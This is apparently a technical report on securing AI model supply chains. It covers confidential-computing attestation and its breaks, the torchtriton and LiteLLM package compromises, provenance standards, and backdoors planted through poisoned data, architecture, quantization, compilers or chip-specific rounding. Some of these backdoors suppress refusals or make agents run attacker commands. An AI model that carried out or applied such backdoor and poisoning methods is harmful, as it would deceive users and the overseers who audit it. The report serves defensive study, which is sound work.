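Hashing the weights again could reveal the change, but the malicious code could also alter the check or restore the original weights before the check runs. Running the check in a separate process with its own permissions would be better, but keeping untrusted code out of the server is more reliable.

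### What a trusted execution environment isolates

A company that rents a server also has to consider the cloud provider, whose administrators can normally read or change anything in memory. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. For AI serving, it combines two parts:

- **A confidential virtual machine.** The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't access. Intel calls the technology TDX, and AMD's version is SEV-SNP.
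- **A GPU in confidential mode.** The GPU reserves a protected area of its memory and blocks the host from reading it. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested this barrier on an NVIDIA H100 by trying to read the GPU's control registers from outside. In normal mode, 7.94% of the locations returned a value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable locations, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what they all do.

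The encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU also left some information exposed. An attacker on the host could see when the driver sent certain commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them, but couldn't read their contents. The duration of some transfers revealed their size. The researchers found no way to read the weights, but they couldn't assess one of the six data paths because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

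The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell generation does. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell added this protection, while *CloakLM* (2026) says that weights there are still unencrypted and protected only by access controls. NVIDIA's release notes describe encrypted traffic to the memory chips for one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000. In data-centre GPUs, the memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the memory physically, and would probably destroy the package in the process.

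A confidential virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs to itself. According to the GPUHammer paper, this also prevents the attack it describes on another customer's model, because the attacker's data is never in the same memory as the model.

### How a client checks the server

Before the support company sends any customer data, it can ask the hardware to prove what it is running. The process has four main steps:

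1. When the virtual machine starts, the CPU measures its software by computing digests and signs the result.
2. A verifier inside the virtual machine requests the GPU's certificates. It checks that they lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them.
3. The GPU signs a report with digests of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares these with the values NVIDIA has published.
4. The company checks the CPU's signed statement against the software it expects, then opens an encrypted connection to the virtual machine.

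The GPU's report doesn't identify the model. To know which weights the server is using, the company must include in the measured software a program that checks the weights' digest or signature. The attestation then shows that this program was present at startup, and the program blocks any other model. This check can't protect the weights from a flaw in the serving software, because an attacker who exploits one is already inside the protected area.

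### The cost of confidential serving

*Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4% to 8% throughput loss on H100 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss, but the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

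| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Serving on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Serving on one GPU, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The protection slows communication with the GPU but not the calculations themselves. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the commands once and submitted them as a group, the slowdown was only 4%. Encrypting the traffic between multiple GPUs adds further overhead.

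Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the overhead is low. But they also published the poor results a company would get if it turned on the protection without tuning its software. They didn't measure how long the server takes to start or to complete attestation.

### TEE.fail and the limits of attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU's half of this arrangement. The attacker places a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system, after which the attack takes only three minutes.

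The interposer lets an attacker learn secrets without breaking the encryption directly. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, as long as the encryption key doesn't change. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat therefore knows that the underlying value has repeated, and can gradually work out a program's secret key by watching the program use it.

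The most valuable keys sign attestations. The researchers extracted some from fully updated machines that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy, according to The Hacker News (2025). With a stolen key, an attacker can claim that a server is protected when it isn't. The researchers used this false claim to run AI workloads without protection while still passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without attacking the GPU itself.

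Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, target the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5. Battering RAM uses an interposer to make two addresses point to the same memory location.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix for TEE.fail. Software can't change how the processor encrypts its memory, so a full fix would need new hardware. Intel's older SGX design for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write.

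Physical security doesn't always keep attestation keys safe, because some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, an older generation, derive their attestation keys. The attack ran code on the processor's built-in security chip and then exploited weak access controls to read the secret.

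A trusted execution environment still protects the support company from other customers and from an administrator who has only ordinary remote access. The company has to trust the chip makers, the software inside the virtual machine and the people who can physically reach the server. Attestation doesn't prove where a machine is, and someone with a stolen key could pass off a computer they control as a protected cloud server. The company therefore needs separate evidence that its server is in the provider's guarded data centre.

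## Verifying how the framework and the model were built

All of the protections described so far run in software that somebody else built, so a malicious package can defeat them. The support company installs PyTorch, Transformers and their dependencies before it downloads any weights. A malicious package among them could steal the company's keys, alter the model in memory or make a signature check succeed for any file. Attackers have reached AI developers this way at least three times, once through PyTorch and twice through LiteLLM.

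### The fake torchtriton package

PyTorch publishes a nightly version for people who want the newest code. In December 2022 this version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public index that pip uses by default, so an attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package. The nightly installation instructions had pip search both places, and pip installed the copy from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

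According to PyTorch's announcement, anyone who used pip to install the nightly version for Linux between December 25 and December 30 received the attacker's package. The package collected passwords and keys from the machine, but only if a program imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable version was unaffected. The PyTorch team learned of the package on the afternoon of December 30. They then renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name.

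### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call more than a hundred model services through the same interface. It often stores the keys to all of them, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that LiteLLM is downloaded over 95 million times a month.

The March attack began in Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system. Akamai reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project and used it on March 19 to redirect 76 of the project's 77 version tags to malicious code. Build systems that requested Trivy by those tags then ran that code. The attackers obtained the token that LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI. LiteLLM lists as a contributing factor that all its build steps shared one environment.

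On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly. *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next* (Hopper, 2026) reports that neither had a matching release on GitHub. According to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until their machine crashed.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the exposure time as 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives it as about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI received and quarantined the uploads. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

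### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists isolated environments for security scans, a separate repository for releases, signed container images and publishing to PyPI without a long-lived token. Seven months later, an attacker used that process to release malware. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack through these steps:

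1. On May 27, a LiteLLM employee accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.
2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub doesn't ask for a second login factor when somebody uses such a token.
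3. The attacker used LiteLLM's build system to collect tokens from two more engineers.
4. The attacker proposed changing the release process to take its source code from a different repository. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the approval rule.
5. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule a few days earlier so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

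The substitute repository belonged to `Berri-AI`, while the real one belongs to `BerriAI`, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on October 21. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, credits researchers at the security company Upwind with the first report. LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen at 13:23. The last container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

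The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but that figure includes automated copies, so it is not a count of infected machines. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud accounts could use.

### What would have stopped each attack

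| Control | torchtriton | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file made before the attack | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Blocks it at first | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Publishing tied to a build service | No effect | Removes the token the attackers stole | Was in use and failed |
| Signed build record, checked by the user | Helps if the user expects PyTorch's identity | Reveals a missing record | Probably passes |
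| Independent rebuild from the official source | Reveals a difference | Reveals a difference | Reveals a difference |

A lock file lists every package an application needs, with its exact version and digest. The installer rejects anything else, so with one the support company would have kept installing its earlier copy of LiteLLM. This works only if the digest was recorded before the attack. A lock file created during those two hours would have contained the malware's digest, and every later check would have passed. Pip's routine check of a downloaded package has the same weakness. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the March malware passed that check because the attackers had published it with genuine credentials.

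Many users have no lock file. PyPI compared the downloads of the malicious March versions with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, and LiteLLM says the image was not affected.

A waiting period, or cooldown, gives other people time to find the malware. Both LiteLLM attacks lasted only hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. The fake torchtriton was online for about five days, so a three-day wait would have stopped protecting people before PyTorch discovered it. Waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM told its users to stay on version 1.106.2 after the October attack, but Park notes that the company was due to disclose a separate vulnerability on October 27. Anyone who had pinned the old version then needed to update again within a week.

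PyPI's Trusted Publishing ties publication to a build service. A project registers the repository and workflow that may publish its releases. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, which issues a short-lived token. This would have left no permanent PyPI token to steal in March, but it didn't block the upload in October because the attacker ran the registered workflow itself.

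PyPI can also store signed attestations that identify the workflow behind each release. They would have exposed the March uploads if LiteLLM had already been publishing them and users had checked for them. They would not have automatically protected torchtriton's users, because the attacker legitimately owned that name on PyPI and could have produced valid attestations for it. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release in October. A record of that build would probably have identified the genuine workflow, but one that also listed the source might have revealed the extra hyphen in `Berri-AI`.

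LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key for container images with keyless signing, but the October attacker didn't need to steal a key.

A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source and get identical bytes. Rebuilding LiteLLM's October release from the official repository would have produced a different package from the malicious one, regardless of who had signed it. But a mismatch is evidence of tampering only if ordinary releases match their source, and LiteLLM's did not. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) compared the package's source files with the public code. Apart from five edited files, the release matched a later commit than the one its version tag pointed to. Four of those edits also appeared in legitimate releases, so an automated comparison would have raised an alarm before October too,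 and LiteLLM's users might have learned to ignore it.

### SLSA levels

SLSA's build levels describe how hard it is to forge a record of a build. They do not rate the quality of the software.

| Level | Requirement | What an attacker must do to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Compromise the service or exploit a weakness in it |
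| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | Break through the service's stronger protections |

LiteLLM had listed SLSA provenance as a planned step after March. Even at level 3, a build service would carry out and record the instructions it received in October. Preventing that attack required controlling who could change the instructions. SLSA has a separate source track for this, but an attacker with the owner's token can turn off many of the protections that track relies on.

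SLSA provenance commonly takes the form of an in-toto statement, a format OMS also uses. The statement's subject lists files and their digests, and its predicate contains a claim about those files. In SLSA provenance, the claim describes how the files were produced.

The support company could use the same statement for its fine-tuned model:

| Part of the statement | What the company would record |
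|---|---|
| Subject | The digest of each new weight file |
| Build type | Fine-tuning with a particular training framework |
| Parameters | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed |
| Dependencies | Digests of Meta's weights, the support tickets, the training code and the container image |
| Builder | The identity of the training service |

A statement that an engineer writes by hand on the machine that trained the model reaches only level 1. For level 2, a training service that the engineer doesn't control has to produce and sign the statement.

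SLSA's build levels do not guarantee a complete list of dependencies, so the company should reject a statement that omits the base weights or the tickets. An omitted dataset is harder to discover than an omitted software library, because nobody can reliably recover a list of training examples from the weights.

in-toto can also connect several steps. Suppose the training statement gives the new weights the digest X. The statement from the quantization tool must then list X as its input. If somebody replaces the weights between the two steps, the tool records a different digest and the chain breaks. An in-toto policy specifies which steps must happen, in what order, and who may sign each one. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, suggest that it could enforce rules for a model's whole life.

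### Why nobody can easily repeat a training run

A user who distrusts a software package can rebuild it, often within minutes. A training run is much harder to repeat, partly because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1.

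A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order depends on which processors finish first. Training feeds each result into the next step, so tiny differences spread through the weights, and the digests no longer match. PyTorch has a setting that forces it to use repeatable methods where they exist, though these are often slower. Even with this setting, PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across versions or hardware, according to its documentation.

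The cost of retraining rules out most independent checks of large models. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 70B took 7 million GPU hours. At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU hour, a second run would cost $14 million. Repeating the run would also require the same data, which Meta has not released. Even if a dataset is public, when it consists of web addresses, the content at those addresses may have changed.

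Smaller steps are more practical to repeat. Liu and Tsai reproduced most of the quantized files they tried once they had worked out the missing settings. The support company could also rerun its own fine-tuning on the same hardware and compare the digests. For the original training, it has to rely on records made at the time.

### How Atlas records a training run

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, makes these records automatically and uses trusted hardware to protect them. It runs beside Kubeflow, a platform for machine-learning pipelines. For a fine-tuning run, it works as follows:

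1. Atlas hashes every input, including the dataset and the base weights, and asks a verification service to check them.
2. It runs the training code in a trusted execution environment, which measures the hardware, firmware and software.
3. During training, it records changes to the weights, the settings and the configuration. In a data-processing step, it would record changes to the dataset instead.
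4. At the end, it hashes the outputs and combines everything in one attestation. This includes the digests of the inputs' own attestations, which link the new model to its predecessors.
5. It signs the attestation with a key generated in the trusted execution environment and sends it to a public log based on Sigstore's Rekor.

The hardware matters most in steps 2 and 5. Without it, the company that rents out the training machines could run different code, or shorten the run to save money, and still sign a record of the run it had promised. The hardware provides an environment that signs the record, runs software a user can check, and keeps the company from reading a private dataset.

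A downstream user, or a service acting for that user, first confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the model's digest matches the known good value in the log. The user or service then checks the hardware's evidence that the pipeline ran the expected code, and finally follows the chain back to earlier models and datasets, as far as the user's policy requires. These checks need only the records, so a hospital could let others verify a model without showing them its patients' data.

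Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, and a model that ranks search results. Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, mostly from generating records. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

The Atlas paper describes these tests as preliminary, and the models were far smaller than the support company's. Atlas's trusted hardware also protected only the CPU, while large language models are trained mostly on GPUs. A full system would also need confidential GPUs, which slow training further, and nobody appears to have measured the combined slowdown.

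Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and it excludes physical attacks. An attacker with an attestation key stolen through TEE.fail could therefore sign a convincing record of a training run that never happened.

### The 2026 signed-chain proposal

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain that extends to each answer the model gives. It is a single-author Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one has no formal standing. It is dated March 31, 2026, was due to expire on October 2, and reports no tests.

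The chain has five signed records, each containing the digest of the one before:

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Training data | One digest for the whole collection, with claims about licences and screening for poison |
| Weights | Digest of the model and a link to the training data |
| Quantization (optional) | Digests before and after, the tool used, and the error in each layer |
| Deployment | The model, the server's public key and a hardware attestation |
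| Answer | Digests of the question and answer, the model's identity and the time |

The first record uses a Merkle tree with one leaf for each training document. A publisher could use it to prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, the proof would need about 24 digests. The publisher can't easily use the tree to prove that it left a document out, which a copyright holder may want to know.

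Unlike Atlas, the proposal doesn't require trusted hardware during training, so the training records are only the publisher's own signed claims. The hardware attestation in the deployment record could provide stronger evidence about which model is running. Without it, a provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model could keep signing answers with the old model's digest.

Checking the quantization record may not reveal an attack that the draft itself describes, in which a model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. The draft recommends rejecting a converted model if the rounding errors are unusually large, which might catch somebody who altered the weights during conversion. But if the attacker prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding activates the behaviour, the errors could look normal and the converted model would pass.

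Signing every answer would still help in a dispute. If the support assistant gave a customer dangerous advice, the company could show which answer the provider's server had signed, for which question, and when.

### AI bills of materials

Provenance describes how a model was made, and a bill of materials lists what is in it. Software companies already use these lists to find products that contain a vulnerable library. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, have added fields for AI.

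| Subject | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX, since version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type, training information, settings, limitations | Task, architecture, inputs, outputs, limitations |
| Data | Source, size, collection method, known bias, sensitive information | Datasets used, contents, sensitivity, governance |
| Results | Metrics and decision thresholds | Performance metrics, with confidence intervals |
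| Other | Energy use, safety risk, standards met | Intended users, ethical and fairness considerations |
| Files | Digests, licences, suppliers, dependencies | Digests, licences, suppliers, dependencies |

Most of the AI fields are optional, so a file can be valid and contain almost nothing about the training data. The publisher usually has to fill them in. A tool can calculate digests and copy the architecture from `config.json`, but it can't determine from the weights who collected the data or what bias it contains. Tools that generate a bill of materials for somebody else's model therefore depend on the model card, and their output has the same gaps.

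Those gaps are large. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that publishers filled in the training section most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Records of datasets are also unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest. Both studies measured the documentation that a bill of materials would draw on, rather than finished bills, and practice may have improved since.

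Sharif objects that the bill-of-materials formats SPDX and CycloneDX offer no cryptographic verification. A publisher can still sign a bill of materials, as in Mikhalev's Kubernetes test, but a signature can't correct a false or missing entry.

### What the EU and the US ask for

The EU's AI Act requires documentation of how a model was made, but not signed provenance or a particular bill of materials. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document the training process, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components, but the Digital Omnibus amendment of 2026 delayed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.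 Sharif presents his signed chain as evidence of compliance with several articles, including Article 15.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more specific about software. From December 2027, manufacturers of products with digital elements must draw up a machine-readable bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. That would include a package such as LiteLLM in a commercial product. The act has no matching list of fields for training data.

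No general federal law in the US requires provenance for AI models. NIST's SP 800-218A, a voluntary 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, recommends tracking the provenance of models and data and verifying their integrity before use. In January 2026, memorandum M-26-05 from the White House budget office ended a uniform requirement for suppliers of software to the government to attest to secure development. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs and may ask for a bill of materials in its contracts.

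## Harmful behaviour that integrity checks cannot see

Even if the support company had a complete and accurate signed record of its model, from the training data to the server, the model could still be harmful. An integrity check compares a file's bytes with those of an approved version, so it passes a model that was already harmful when somebody approved it. It also passes a model that behaves differently because of something outside the file, such as the chip that runs it.

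| Where the attacker hides the harm | When it appears | What a comparison of digests shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | When the input contains a trigger | A match |
| The model's structure | When the input contains a trigger, even after retraining | A match |
| Weights prepared for quantization | After an honest conversion | A match for the original; the converted file is new |
| Weights prepared for a compiler | After an honest compilation | A match for the file that went in |
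| Weights prepared for one kind of chip | Only on that chip | A match |

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Language models first learn from huge collections of web text in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. To reach that share for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads), an attacker would have to write about 155,000 documents of ordinary length.

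*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The trained models produced normal text until the trigger appeared, and then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked equally well at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

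The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The support company therefore can't count on a large number of genuine tickets to dilute an attack. But the poisoned examples in this test included the harmful answers, while the company's customers write only the tickets and its staff write the replies. An attacker who can only submit tickets would find it harder to poison the training.

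Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic describes the behaviours in the study as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

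### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, but stated as fact that, in a certain situation, the computer downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address.

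The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include.

| Model size (parameters) | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

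Each percentage is the share of test prompts that led to the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the risk in a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command. They also scored about the same as clean models on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest). A company that tested such an agent without the kind of file path that triggers the command would probably approve it.

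The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to this attack. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That number is uncertain because it comes from one training run, and another run with 20 times as many poisoned documents gave 0.8%. The file-path trigger might have worked more often, but the researchers didn't test it with so few documents. The success rate rose with size across the three models, which suggests that larger models could be more vulnerable, but nobody has repeated the experiment near 70 billion parameters.

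### Backdoors in the structure of a model

Retraining a model from scratch on clean data removes any backdoor that came from poisoned data, but not one built into the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers and the connections between them.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They added a connection from the input image directly to a late layer. It used only fixed arithmetic, so it had no parameters for training to adjust. The connection had almost no effect on ordinary images, but a small checkerboard in the corner of an image made it send values large enough to overwhelm the rest of the network.

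The researchers compared this backdoor with two that are stored in the weights. The first row of the table gives accuracy on images that contain the trigger. There are ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

| | Poisoned data | Hand-edited weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the trigger | 10.1% | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| After fine-tuning on new images | Backdoor fades slowly | Backdoor disappears after one pass | Backdoor remains |
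| After retraining from scratch | Backdoor gone | Backdoor gone | Backdoor remains |

Without the trigger, the model with the altered architecture scored 80.2%, close to the 81.4% of a clean model. After the researchers retrained the altered model to recognise celebrities, the checkerboard trigger made it label every face as Will Smith. An attacker can't choose the label in advance with this design, because the added connection affects all possible answers in the same way.

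It is also visible to anyone who reads the model's code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recommend rejecting any architecture that has a direct path from input to output with no trainable parameters. This is practical for conventional designs but harder for computer-generated ones, because they often contain unusual connections.

The support company gets the architecture of its Llama model from the Transformers library, so a malicious publisher would have to persuade it to run custom code to change the model's computation. Formats such as ONNX store the computation along with the weights, so a publisher can change it in the model file itself. *ShadowLogic* describes a change of this kind that turns off a language model's safeguards when a prompt begins with a particular phrase.

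### Models that change when someone converts them

An attacker can use quantization to hide harmful behaviour because many different weights round to the same value. Suppose a converter can store only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a group of weights. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 then becomes 0.3. The attacker starts with a model that is harmful after conversion, then adjusts the full-precision weights within those ranges until the full-precision model behaves well. The converter still produces the harmful version because the adjusted weights round to the same values as before.

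Researchers have used this method to make language models that appeared normal at full precision but wrote insecure code or worked a brand name into their answers after a user quantized them. The user could run a trustworthy converter on a correctly signed file and still get the harmful model. Repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai did with popular GGUF files, wouldn't reveal the attack, because a correct conversion would produce the same harmful file again.

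A compiler can have a similar effect. It translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, merging or reordering operations to make the model faster. Developers generally assume that this changes the results only by harmless rounding. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle et al., 2026) cites research in which attackers used those rounding differences to plant a trigger that makes a model misbehave only after compilation. The researchers tested the attack on six models with three unmodified commercial compilers. Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found no problem. Afterwards, the trigger worked every time, while the model's answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same.

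A converted file has new bytes, so it needs its own signature. It also needs its own tests, because results for the original may not apply to it. The support company should test the four-bit file that it will serve and sign that file only if it passes. Compilation often happens as the server starts, so there is no finished file to sign beforehand. The company can instead keep the compiler's version and settings fixed and run its tests through the same software as the live service.

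### One file on two chips

In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that depends on the hardware running the model (*Weight2Shell*, 2026). The researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a Qwen model on an Apple computer answered the request, the Calculator program opened. When the same model ran on an NVIDIA A100, the agent only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 digests, and nothing in the model checked the name of the device.

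The difference comes from extremely small numbers. Many model weights use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and some hardware and software treat its smallest values as zero. CertiK doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰ on each machine. The A100 doubled them all correctly, while the Apple machine returned zero for every one.

The researchers turned this into a backdoor by training a gate, a part of the network that controls how much of a signal passes through. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the gate's tiny value becomes zero on the Apple machine but stays nonzero on the NVIDIA one. In one experiment, the signal that remained on the NVIDIA machine suppressed the model's refusals. In the other, it suppressed a malicious command that the researchers had already taught the model, so the command ran only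 on the Apple machine.

| Test | Apple M5 Max | NVIDIA A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests that the original model refused | Refusals, as before | No refusal wording in any answer |
| 18 further requests | Refusal wording in 17 answers | None |
| Greeting sent to the coding agent | Opened Calculator | Polite reply |

Antipov (2026) reports the refusal figures in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* and points out that the test looked only for typical refusal phrases. An answer without one may still have failed to give the user what they asked for. The greeting could open a program only because the agent had permission to run commands. The tests were small, but they prove that identical files can behave differently in a way the attacker chose.

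Loose and colleagues had measured a similar attack more thoroughly in June, using two chips that are much more alike. Their model was meant to write insecure code on an NVIDIA A100 and safe code on an NVIDIA H200. Before they added the insecure behaviour, 11.8% of its answers to a set of difficult programming tasks contained a vulnerability. Afterwards, the figure was 49.0% on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. The model's scores on two general tests changed by less than two percentage points. An auditor testing the model on an H200 would have seen little sign of the insecure behaviour that customers served from A100s would have encountered.

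Two simple changes each broke a version of the attack in which the model only marked its answers with an invisible character. Running the whole model in 32-bit arithmetic, or removing the smallest 10% of its weights, reduced the share of prompts on which the two chips gave their assigned marks from 100% to below 1%. However, 32-bit arithmetic makes a model considerably slower, and an attacker who expected either defence might design the attack to withstand it. The experiments also processed one request at a time. A busy server groups requests together, which can change the rounding and might make the attack less reliable.

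*HAMLOCK*, by Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, describes how an attacker who also controls the hardware can divide a backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. This makes the backdoor harder to find by examining the model alone.

### Detecting a backdoor

Testing can't try every possible trigger. If the trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. A tester might still hope to find signs of a backdoor in some cleverer way, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this isn't always possible. They considered two kinds of tester:

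- **A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers.** An attacker can add a component to any classifier that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in small changes to the input. If it does, the component changes the answer. Without the attacker's private key, finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature.
- **A tester who can also read all the weights and the training data.** Here the proof covers only certain simple networks that start from a layer of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

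Both proofs rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The first assumes that signatures cannot be forged in practice, as does model signing. If that assumption were false, this backdoor would become detectable, but attackers could also forge the signatures on models.

The theory rules out a general test that certifies any model as free of backdoors, at least for a tester who can only query the model. It doesn't show that every real backdoor is undetectable. The signature component might be obvious to someone who could inspect the model, and the stronger result doesn't cover language models.

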